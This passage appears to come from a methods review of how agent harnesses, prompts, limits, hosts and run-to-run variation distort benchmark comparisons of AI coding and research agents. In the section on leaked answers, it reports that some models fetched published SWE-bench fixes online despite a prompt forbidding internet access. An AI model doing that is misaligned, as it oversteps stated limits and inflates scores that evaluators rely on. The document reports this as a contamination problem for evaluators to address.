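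The model then writes its request. In a structured call, it names a tool and fills in labelled arguments, such as the file's path, the old line and the new one. Developers train their models to mark these calls in particular ways, and software on the server converts the marked text into a standard form. If that software doesn't recognise the model's markings, the harness receives ordinary text instead of a call. A shell command avoids this conversion, but the model has to get the quotation marks and special characters right itself.

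If the parser rejects the request, a specific error message from the harness, such as "missing path", gives the model something to correct. A harness that ends the trial after a few bad replies turns the same mistake into a failure.

Finally, the harness puts the result into the context, often after shortening it. mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and end of any output longer than 10,000 characters. This puts a model that prints the whole configuration file at a disadvantage, because it may miss the line it has to change, while a model that searches for the line will find it.

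### Editing files and making several calls

To edit a file, some harnesses require the model to give the exact old text and its replacement. Others require a patch, which lists the changed lines with a few unchanged ones around them, or have the model rewrite the whole file. A single wrong space can invalidate an exact replacement, so practice with the format helps. The format matters less if the model can also edit files through the shell. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 of the 45 hard tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 with the tools. With the editing tools but no shell, it solved 34. Weaker models may depend more on a familiar format.

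Some models request several actions in one reply, such as reading three files at once. They lose this advantage if the harness carries out only one call per reply. Limits can also favour one style. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps per trial and counted each reply as one step, so a model that reads three files at once uses one step, while a model that reads them one at a time uses three. A limit on tool calls would count three calls for both models.

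The number of calls also varies widely between models. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace counted an average of 13 tool calls per trial for Claude Opus 4.7 in ReAct, 16 for GPT-5.5, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini answered 69% of the questions correctly and Opus 56%, so making many calls isn't a sign of a weak agent. But a limit of 20 calls would probably have cut short far more of Gemini's trials than Opus's.

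### Recovering from errors

In Wang and Huang's tests on a Windows computer, the smallest Qwen3.5 model often wrote Unix-style paths without quotation marks. The pi harness has no tool for listing a directory, so the model had to use the shell, which returned the error "cd: too many arguments". In one trial, the model sent the same failing command 273 times, until the error messages filled its context. The same model scored 0.79 on that task in Mingbird, which has a separate tool for listing directories and blocks repeated calls.

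Wang and Huang also switched off one of Mingbird's rules against repetition. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model produced required files only with the rule on, and the reverse never happened. A model may therefore seem unable to recover because its harness lacks a feature.

Starace measured recovery as the share of trials with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. In ReAct on the harder questions, this was 65% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for Opus 4.7. But Starace's counts suggest that GPT-5.5 was also more accurate in trials without an error, answering 85% correctly compared with 58% for Opus. Accuracy was about 20 points lower in trials with an error for GPT-5.5 and about 30 points lower for Opus. After allowing for this, the models' difference in recovery is nearer 10 points than 36. Only 21 of Opus's trials contained an error, so even this difference could be chance.

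Starace also reports that models recovered more often in the planner-actor-rater harness than in ReAct, averaging 57% against 38%. Haiku accounts for much of this difference. It had only one trial with an error in the planner-actor-rater harness and answered correctly, so its recovery rate there was 100%. For Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, the rates rose by about 5 points at most.

### Search tools hosted by developers

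Several model developers run search tools on their own servers. Inspect, the evaluation software in Starace's two planning harnesses, sent each model's web searches to its developer's tool where one existed, so Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 could get different results for the same query. That is appropriate for comparing products, but a comparison of models should send every search to one outside service, though some models may have had less training with it.

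Hosted tools also need their own connections to the harness. Inspect still blocked Gemini from combining hosted search with ordinary tools such as a shell after Google lifted that restriction in March 2026. Starace had to patch Inspect before Gemini could use the same combination of tools as the other models. Hosted searches don't always appear in the logs, so counts of tool calls in these harnesses may be too low for some developers' models.

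### How training on one harness creates a match

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks inside a harness, and training makes the kinds of replies that led to success more likely. Replies that the harness can't parse achieve nothing, so they become rarer. The model gets better at the tasks in general, but it also learns habits that fit this harness, such as using its tool names, its editing format and its way of ending a trial. Those habits can cause errors in another harness.

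An experiment in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) at first seems to show such a match. The researchers ran three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE and Devstral-2, on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They wrote nano-agent themselves, so no developer had trained a model in it. DeepSWE's developers made it by training Qwen3-32B for coding in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs.

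| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 | −28.6 |
| DeepSWE | 31.4 | 34.4 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 23.9 | +7.5 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE by 32.1 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 in R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE was trained in. The gap narrows mostly because Devstral-2 scores much lower in R2E-Gym, while DeepSWE gains only 3 points there.

Qwen3-32B provides a better test, because it is the same model without DeepSWE's extra training. If that training had tied DeepSWE to R2E-Gym, DeepSWE should gain more than Qwen3-32B from moving there:

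(34.4 − 31.4) − (23.9 − 16.4) = 3.0 − 7.5 = −4.5

DeepSWE's extra training added 15 points in nano-agent, a harness it had never used, and 10.5 in R2E-Gym, so the training carried over well to the new harness. This is the opposite of what a match between model and harness predicts, which is a larger gain in R2E-Gym.

The near-tie also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The scores in the table use each developer's recommended temperature. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 led by 43.4 points in nano-agent. It also led by 16.2 points in R2E-Gym, because DeepSWE's score there fell to 19.2%.

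Bjarnason and colleagues did not test why Devstral-2 does so much worse in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. The two harnesses have different tools, and R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per trial while nano-agent allowed 500. At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts. This suggests that it could solve many of the tasks it failed, and that something in the harness, such as the call limit or the reply format, often prevented it from doing so.

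Other work provides better evidence for a match. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another, while the scores of untrained base models varied far less. Polar's results also suggest a match, since training inside a harness helped a Qwen model far more in Codex than in Qwen Code, where it had little left to learn. A match is therefore plausible, but a model's high score in its own training harness does not establish one. Researchers also need to know how the base model's score changes between the same harnesses.

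### Two faults that affected only some models

Even a model that suits an interface can fail trials because of a fault in it. OpenCode cut off Qwen3.8-27B's replies when they reached 32,000 tokens, while the model was still reasoning and had not yet requested an action. As a result, 32 of the 34 trials that ended this way left the files unchanged. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cut-off, and 69% of the 52 trials with a cut-off reply passed. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote more than 13,000 tokens in one reply. Liu and Han recorded no such failures in OpenCode for the other Qwen model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

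When Liu and Han dropped every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost a trial, OpenCode's deficit shrank from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. Cut-off replies could explain about half of the deficit. To test this, they gave OpenCode the prompt Claude Code uses to tell the model to continue, and reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without changing any files. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test was weak because few replies in the rerun needed the prompt.

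The unreadable error code in Starace's experiment affected only Claude models, because it came from Anthropic's web-fetching tool. When a trial's context grew too long, Inspect removed old tool calls, including some that contained web addresses. If Claude then tried to open one of those addresses, the tool returned the error. The next request sent the faulty result back to Anthropic's server, which rejected it, and the trial ended. Starace patched Anthropic's client library partway through, but 314 Claude trials still ended because of this error. On the harder questions, it ended 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 trials in the planner-actor-rater harness and none in ReAct.

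### Whether to count failed trials as wrong, drop them or rerun them

Dropping those 43 trials doubles Opus's gap between the two harnesses, from 14 to 28 points, and changes how Opus compares with other families. In the planner-actor-rater harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 77.9%. Opus is behind both at 69.8% if the failed trials count as wrong, and ahead of both at 83.7% if they are excluded.

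Suppose that a share m of a model's trials failed because of a fault, and that it passed a share q of the rest. If it would have passed a share p of the failed trials, its score without the fault would have been

(1 − m)q + mp

Counting the failed trials as wrong sets p to 0. Dropping them sets p equal to q, which assumes that they were no harder than the others. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, the range of possible scores is exactly m wide. For Opus, m is 43 out of 258, or 16.7%, and the score lies between 69.8% and 86.4%. If two models differ by less than the share of failed trials, how those trials are counted could decide which model ranks higher.

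Opus would have beaten GPT-5.5 if it had passed at least 22 of the 43 failed trials. It passed 84% of the others, so it probably would have, unless the long trials in which the fault occurred were on much harder questions. Starace also reports the same 14-point gap between the two harnesses on the 80 questions that every pairing of model and harness completed at least once. This doesn't independently confirm the gap, because failed trials on those questions still count as wrong.

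How to score a failure depends on its cause. If a model breaks the reply format or reaches a limit, the failure is part of the configuration's performance and should count as wrong, as Liu and Han scored it. A failure caused by an overlong context should also count as wrong. In Starace's experiment, most of these failures involved Haiku in the planner-actor-rater harness and recurred on the same few questions, so a rerun would probably have failed too.

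Trials that fail for reasons unrelated to the agent need to be rerun, because counting them as wrong would penalise whichever agent was running at the time. Starace ran out of credit with Anthropic during the experiment, and the server rejected 1,446 requests before any model received them. Starace excluded these failures and reran the trials. In one of Wang and Huang's repeats with their smallest model, Mingbird led goose by 0.48 excluding the trials interrupted by a server fault, and by 0.32 including them.

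Faults like the one in Anthropic's web-fetching tool are harder to handle because they depend on both the software and what the agent does. The best remedy is to fix the fault and rerun every trial it could have affected, including those that passed. Rerunning only the failures gives a model extra chances. When OpenCode retried the 41 tasks it had failed, with nothing changed, it succeeded 58.5% of the time. Rerunning only those trials would have raised its score without fixing the problem for its users. If a full rerun is too expensive, researchers should report the score both with the failures counted as wrong and with them excluded. Someone choosing a product should use the lower score until the developer fixes the fault.

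### Checks for interface problems and what they cost

The easiest check is to count, for each model, the replies the parser rejected, the calls that returned an error, the replies the harness cut off, and the trials that ended as a result. This requires no extra trials, but the harness has to save the raw replies and someone has to read a sample of them, because automatic searches miss a lot. In Wang and Huang's experiment, 15 trials with pi produced none of the required files. A search for error messages found nothing in 14 of them, although nine of the 15 contained the "too many arguments" message, which pi had passed on as ordinary output. Exit codes are no more reliable. Across all five harnesses, 127 trials produced none of the required files, and 85 of those had ended normally.

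A smoke test is a short run before the main experiment to check that everything works. Each model should use every tool at least once, including search and file editing, and complete at least one long trial. This would reveal a fault like the one Liu and Han found in OpenCode, whose search tool did not work offline because OpenCode downloads the search program on first use. Without the program, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4 points higher. With 45 tasks, differences of that size could be chance.

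Smoke tests are less likely to find rare faults. Qwen3.8-27B had a reply cut off in 38 of 447 OpenCode trials, or 8.5%. At that rate, 10 trials would have a 59% chance of including at least one such reply, and 30 trials would have a 93% chance. Starace's Opus trials in the planner-actor-rater harness cost about 60 cents each on average, so 30 trials at that price would cost about $18 per model. Repeating the test during a long experiment is also worthwhile, because the error in Anthropic's tool first appeared partway through.

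A high rate of parse failures shows a problem, but not what the model would score without it. Researchers can find out by running the same tasks through a second interface, such as one that uses structured calls instead of text commands. Adding a harness for all five of Starace's models on the harder questions cost roughly $420 to $600 in model fees, with three trials per question. Researchers on a small budget can test only the models with many parse failures, plus one with few to check that the new interface isn't simply easier.

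A minimal harness with only a shell removes most differences in tool definitions and editing formats, and Liu and Han's results suggest that it reduces a strong model's accuracy only slightly. But it can require more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps per trial in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 104 in Claude Code and 88 in OpenCode. Because mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten the history, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 trials on the hard tasks, though the other harnesses solved only three of those tasks. For small models, the reply format can matter more than the task, as it did for Qwen3.5, so a comparison of small models needs a second interface as well as the shell.

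## Prompts, reasoning settings, limits and the state of the environment

The wording of a task may affect whether a model uses a tool available to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open-weight models the same questions under five wordings of the instructions. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule contains, and the models had a tool that returns the answer. Under four wordings, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's answer in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered correctly under all five wordings.

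### Why one wording suits some models and not others

Accuracy under a given wording depends on how often the model calls the tool:

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of trials with a tool call, a₁ is the accuracy in those trials, and a₀ is the accuracy in the rest. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time with a call and 48% without. If a new wording lowers its share of calls from 95% to 55%, its accuracy falls by 0.40 × 50 = 20 points. Another model that always calls the tool gains 20 points relative to it, although neither model's knowledge of chemistry has changed.

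Some models almost stopped calling tools when the instructions asked for the answer alone. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of trials under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. It may have treated the instruction as ruling out tool calls as well as explanations. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop on questions about graphs, but the instruction made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The wordings that led to the most calls differed widely across the six models, so no single wording would have been neutral for all of them.

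These shifts were large enough to change rankings. On the molecule questions, 4 of the 15 pairs of models reversed, with each model ahead by more than 5 points under at least one wording. Another 4 pairs reversed on the music questions. Without tools, no pair reversed on any of the five subjects. Structured tool calls solved the problem on molecules for the three models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested with them, but in mathematics Qwen3-8B still called a tool in 24% to 84% of trials, depending on the wording.

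Even a prompt sentence unrelated to the question can change how a model behaves. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool contradicts what they remember. The prompt said that the tool could not be called again. When that sentence was removed, the rate at which a Llama model followed the tool when the tool was right fell by 9.3 points.

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to prompt wording. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is about as much as they vary between runs with the same settings. But those questions need no tools, and an agent makes more decisions that the wording can influence.

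An agent also reads text outside the prompt, such as the code it has to repair. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left the prompt alone and rewrote that code without changing what it does. They renamed variables, swapped the branches of if-statements and inserted code that never runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of four models, but 5.2 in OpenCode, the most of the four. Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

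Liu and Han cite this experiment as evidence that rankings change with the harness. It supports the claim that robustness isn't a fixed property of a model, but the ranking of the models is less certain. The loss was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 configurations, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7 points.

### One prompt, several prompts or a tuned prompt for each model

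Researchers can deal with prompt sensitivity by giving every model one fixed prompt, by averaging over several equivalent prompts, or by tuning a prompt for each model with equal effort. *Matching Matters* (Chi, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all three on 16 command-line tasks, using four pairings of a model with a harness. For each task and pairing, another model read the record of the first attempt and rewrote the task description to clear up what had caused trouble. For example, one task asked for the number of undefeated fighters in each weight class. One rewrite specified that undefeated means no losses, and another that classes without an undefeated fighter should still be listed. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the quality of the work with its cost.

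| Model and harness | Original description | Average over all four rewrites | Pairing's own rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus in Kimi Code | 0.353 | 0.470 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex | 0.250 | 0.457 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Kimi Code | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.517 |
| GLM-5.1 in Qwen Code | 0.389 | 0.446 | 0.498 |

Each column has a different leader. GLM-5.1 ranks first with the original wording but last when scores are averaged over the rewrites. Those averages differ by at most 0.024 across the four pairings, which is too little to support a new ranking with one trial per task and description. They mainly show that GLM-5.1's lead depended on the original wording.

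The last column overstates what tuning achieved. Chi and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it had raised the score or lowered the cost on the same task, so part of the gain is luck. Much of the rest comes from clearer instructions that helped every pairing. On average, a pairing's own rewrites raised its score by 0.198, and those made for the other pairings raised it by 0.101.

A fixed prompt takes few resources and is easy to reproduce, and it is the right choice for a company that will use that prompt in its product. It is less reliable as evidence about models in general. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, the order of two models under a single wording matched their order under the five-wording average for 85% of pairs on molecules and 76% on music. The prompt must also stay fixed when a new model is added. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*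 (2026) found that small edits to the system prompt of a tool-calling benchmark could raise scores as much as further training did.

Averaging over several wordings suits a general comparison better, and it need not require more trials. A researcher who had planned five trials per task can instead run one trial with each of five wordings. Mahmud and colleagues spread their trials over different versions of the code because this gives the most precise average for a given number of trials. The researcher should choose wordings that real users might write, and should do so before seeing any results.

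Tuning prompts is appropriate for finding out how well each model can do, but it can change the ranking considerably. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings under tuned and default prompts agreed only weakly, with an average correlation (Kendall's tau) below 0.5. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best of several prompting methods changed the order of models on five of seven benchmarks.

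Tuning prompts for only some models makes a comparison less fair than tuning none. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. Giving one model its best prompt while its rivals kept their defaults changed its rank. Picking the best prompt after the test has a similar effect. According to *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a score obtained this way measures the prompt search rather than the model. In that study, Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.3% on a tool task with one prompt wording and 55.1% with another. Tuning effort is equal only if every model gets the same number of candidate prompts and the same tuning tasks.

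### Settings with no common scale

Developers usually offer levels of reasoning effort such as low, medium and high, but each developer decides what its levels mean, so two models set to "high" may not reason for equally long. The setting also may not reach the model. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Code requested very high effort from the Qwen models, but the server software ignored the request. Liu and Han noticed this with a test prompt and confirmed that the models reasoned about as much per step as in OpenCode, which requests no particular level. Epoch AI found a similar fault when it ran gpt-oss-120B on Amazon's servers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. The effort setting was lost in forwarding, and the model scored the same at all three levels.

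How much reasoning helps also depends on the harness. When Liu and Han switched reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the pass rate on their 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code and OpenCode it rose by 2 to 3 points, which could easily be chance. Researchers can avoid relying on the labels for reasoning levels by running each model at several levels and reporting how many tokens it used at each.

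The same temperature can suit one model and not another, as with DeepSWE and Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in commonly used benchmark software, so two published scores may unintentionally come from runs at different temperatures. A reasonable approach is to use each developer's recommended value and repeat the closest comparisons at a shared temperature.

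Harnesses can also shorten long histories at different points for different models. In Liu and Han's set-up, Claude Code summarised the history at about 78,000 tokens for the Qwen models and about 168,000 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Using the same cut-off for every model removes this difference, but it also removes an advantage that users of a model with a longer context would have.

Content filters can differ even when the model is the same. Zhu and colleagues describe requests that fail on Microsoft's Azure service and succeed when sent to OpenAI directly. Researchers should count blocked requests separately, because they look like wrong answers in the final score.

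Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in how evaluators access open-weight models. Hosting faults such as truncated replies mostly lower scores, so comparing an open-weight model on an outside host with Claude or GPT on its developer's own servers is likely to understate the open-weight model's ability.

The programming interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one based on OpenAI's. Evaluators can check a host by trying to reproduce the developer's published score, or by running a few tasks on the developer's own service for comparison.

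### Equal limits on steps, tokens, money or time

Most harnesses end a trial when it reaches some limit. Giving every model the same limit may not make the comparison fair, because the result depends on what the limit counts. Suppose three invented models need the following to complete the same task.

| | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Tokens | 40,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
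| Cost | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.12 |
| Time | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Of the three agents, only Fir finishes within 20 steps or within ten minutes, only Elm within 50,000 tokens, and only Hazel for $0.50 or less. Fir writes a lot in each step and runs on fast servers, while Hazel is slow but cheap. All three would pass with generous limits.

Real scores can change just as sharply. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses that Liu and Han compared had almost equal pass rates in the first run, at about 83%. When they recalculated the results, counting every trial with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the pass rates fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. The less the model typically wrote in a harness, the higher the recalculated pass rate. Scores under a tight limit therefore reflect how little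 an agent writes more than how able it is. To measure ability, researchers should set limits that few trials reach and report how many did.

A score-against-cost curve shows the share of tasks an agent solved at or below each budget, so evaluators don't have to choose a single limit. In the main experiment by Chi and colleagues, GLM-5.1 in Qwen Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Codex both solved 18 of 30 tasks, but GLM-5.1 cost $0.63 per solved task and Gemini $2.01. Qwen3.6-Plus in Kimi Code solved 16 at $0.20 each, and it had the best average score across five budget levels when only results within budget counted. A buyer with little to spend would prefer Qwen, while one who cares only about solving the most tasks would choose between the other two.

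Chi and colleagues also merge quality and cost into a single score, but removing the budget part changes which agent wins. A curve of quality against cost lets readers apply their own budget. It is best to publish token counts with the curve, because prices change. Curves from finished trials, like Liu and Han's, may understate what an agent could do on a small budget, since an agent told the limit might have worked more economically. A few new trials with the budget stated in the prompt would test this.

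### Machine resources and operating systems

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of machine resources. At the strictest level, the system immediately shut down any container (the isolated environment a task runs in) that exceeded the task's recommended resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level.

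Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level reduced crashes but didn't detectably improve the score, because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that were impossible before. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.5 points.

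Anthropic found the same pattern in several Claude models but didn't rigorously test other families, so it is unclear how often available memory changes the ranking of models from different developers. It could do so when models approach a task differently. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, which used up the memory on a small machine before they had written any of the solution, while others wrote the calculation themselves and needed far less. Anthropic suggests allowing about three times the recommended resources on this benchmark, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

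The operating system can influence what an agent builds. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports a test of four models given the same prompts on Linux and Windows. When the prompt left the choice open, several models chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. A specific enough prompt overrode this effect. If only some models adapt to the operating system, two models could make the same choice on Linux and different ones on Windows. Microsoft gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

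A folder name can act as a hint to an agent. Microsoft tested which cloud service agents would choose by default, but ran the test under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service, and the testers couldn't tell whether the name was the reason. Rerunning the test under a neutral name would have answered the question. Microsoft also saw agents leave out login checks when the folder name suggested a test or prototype. It recommends using neutral paths and publishing the operating system and software versions.

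### Live web pages and leaked answers

Web tasks change even if the researcher changes nothing. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the live web. BrowseComp-Plus, a later version cited by Zhu and colleagues, uses saved copies of the pages and reports that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. If one model runs in March and another in June, the second may fail on questions that no longer have an answer. Saved pages solve this problem, although they may leave out a page that one of the models would have found. Researchers who need the live web should run the models side by side, alternating between them task by task.

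Agents with internet access may also find the solution online. SWE-bench tasks come from real software projects whose original fixes are public. In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), while Claude models had done so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. If fetching the fix caused that entire difference, it raised their overall pass rate by about 18 points and barely changed Claude's. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access, which they had previously prohibited only in the prompt.

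Claude models do sometimes look up answers. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own models, examined successful trials by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% had retrieved the fix. The model version, the benchmark and the set-up all differed from Liu and Han's, and any of them could explain the contrast.

Cursor then restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version history, which can also contain the fix. Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's lead grew from 12 points to 19, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the difference between the two. Blocking access makes the test less realistic, because programmers and their agents can normally look things up. Testers could allow internet access by using new tasks whose solutions aren't public, but only until someone publishes them.

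## Variation between runs of the same agent

An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even when nothing in the set-up changes. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Verified task in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to the web framework Django. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the "search" run, it looked in a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. In the "check" run, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

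A gap between two models' results therefore includes luck in each model's runs. A researcher can estimate how much of the gap is luck by running each model several times, but not from a single run of each.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which software uses to draw one token at random. A lower temperature makes the draw favour the top scores more strongly. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Two runs can still differ because the scores may not be exactly the same each time.

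Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that kept three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s together first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast language model software orders the additions to suit the batch, the set of requests it processes together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model outputs. A provider's batches depend on how many other customers are sending requests.

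*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one prompt at temperature 0, running the prompt alone and in batches of several sizes. The answer from the batch of 8 diverged from the answer to the prompt run alone at token 58, while the answers from the batches of 32 and 128 matched it. With only one prompt, the test can show that batching sometimes changes the answer, but not how often.

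According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature 0 to batch size. It also showed that software can produce identical output every time if it keeps the order of additions fixed, though this slows processing. Customers of commercial services usually can't choose this option.

Runs of the same agent also vary for reasons outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the text the harness assembles, timeouts and retries, and the results tools return. Replaying recorded tool results removes some of this variation. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, makes only those draws repeatable. Using the same seed for two models doesn't equalize the effect of chance on them, because they assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

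Lowering the temperature can also make an agent less capable, as it did with DeepSWE in R2E-Gym. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it is always right or always wrong on each question. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run is no more precise than before and averaging several runs no longer improves precision.

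### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher for four of the six pairings of model and harness and no lower for the other two. The increases may be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

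Two single runs of the same agent should be expected to differ by less than the range over ten runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. Two runs then differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time and by more than 3 points about one time in six. A new model that beats its predecessor by 2 points in single runs may therefore be no better.

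Runs of the same agent diverge early. With DeepSWE in nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because an early difference has more steps to grow. They didn't test this, and a longer task may also give an agent more chances to recover.

Runs of the same agent often produce different text but reach the same outcome, and much of the variation in scores comes from borderline tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each combination of 16 coding scenarios and two simulated users. The agent passed 15 of the 32 combinations every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

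The amount of variation also depends on the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 64 trials per model on each GAIA question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly, and about 70% of the variance in its results was between trials on the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, and that share was 37%. The paper concludes that GPT-5 is more consistent, but these are shares of different totals. The total variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it was about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5. Multiplying by the shares gives a variance between trials on the same question of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. A researcher would therefore need more trials to measure GPT-5's score on these questions as precisely as GPT-4o's.

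### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Two agents with the same average score can differ in consistency. Suppose one agent, Oak, always passes the same half of the tasks, while another, Pine, has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt. Both average 50%. With five attempts at each task, Oak passes 50% of the tasks at least once, while Pine passes 97%. But Oak passes 50% of the tasks all five times, and Pine only 3%.

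The probability that at least one of k trials passes is called pass@k, and the probability that all k pass is pass^k. If an agent makes m trials at each task and passes cᵢ of them on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m trials, C(m − cᵢ, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, and C(cᵢ, k) is the number that contain only passes. For example, if an agent passes 6 of 10 trials on a task, there are 45 possible pairs of trials, of which 6 contain only failures and 15 contain only passes. Its pass@2 on that task is 39/45, or 87%, and its pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

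In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE had a pass rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the corresponding figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

Pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out a successful attempt, such as by running a program's tests. For an agent that handles refunds, pass^k is more relevant, because every customer gets only one attempt. A comparison has to use the same k for every model, since some models gain more from extra attempts than others. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in business software. For the four models that made repeated attempts, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, but the gain varied substantially between models.

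### The standard error of a difference between two models

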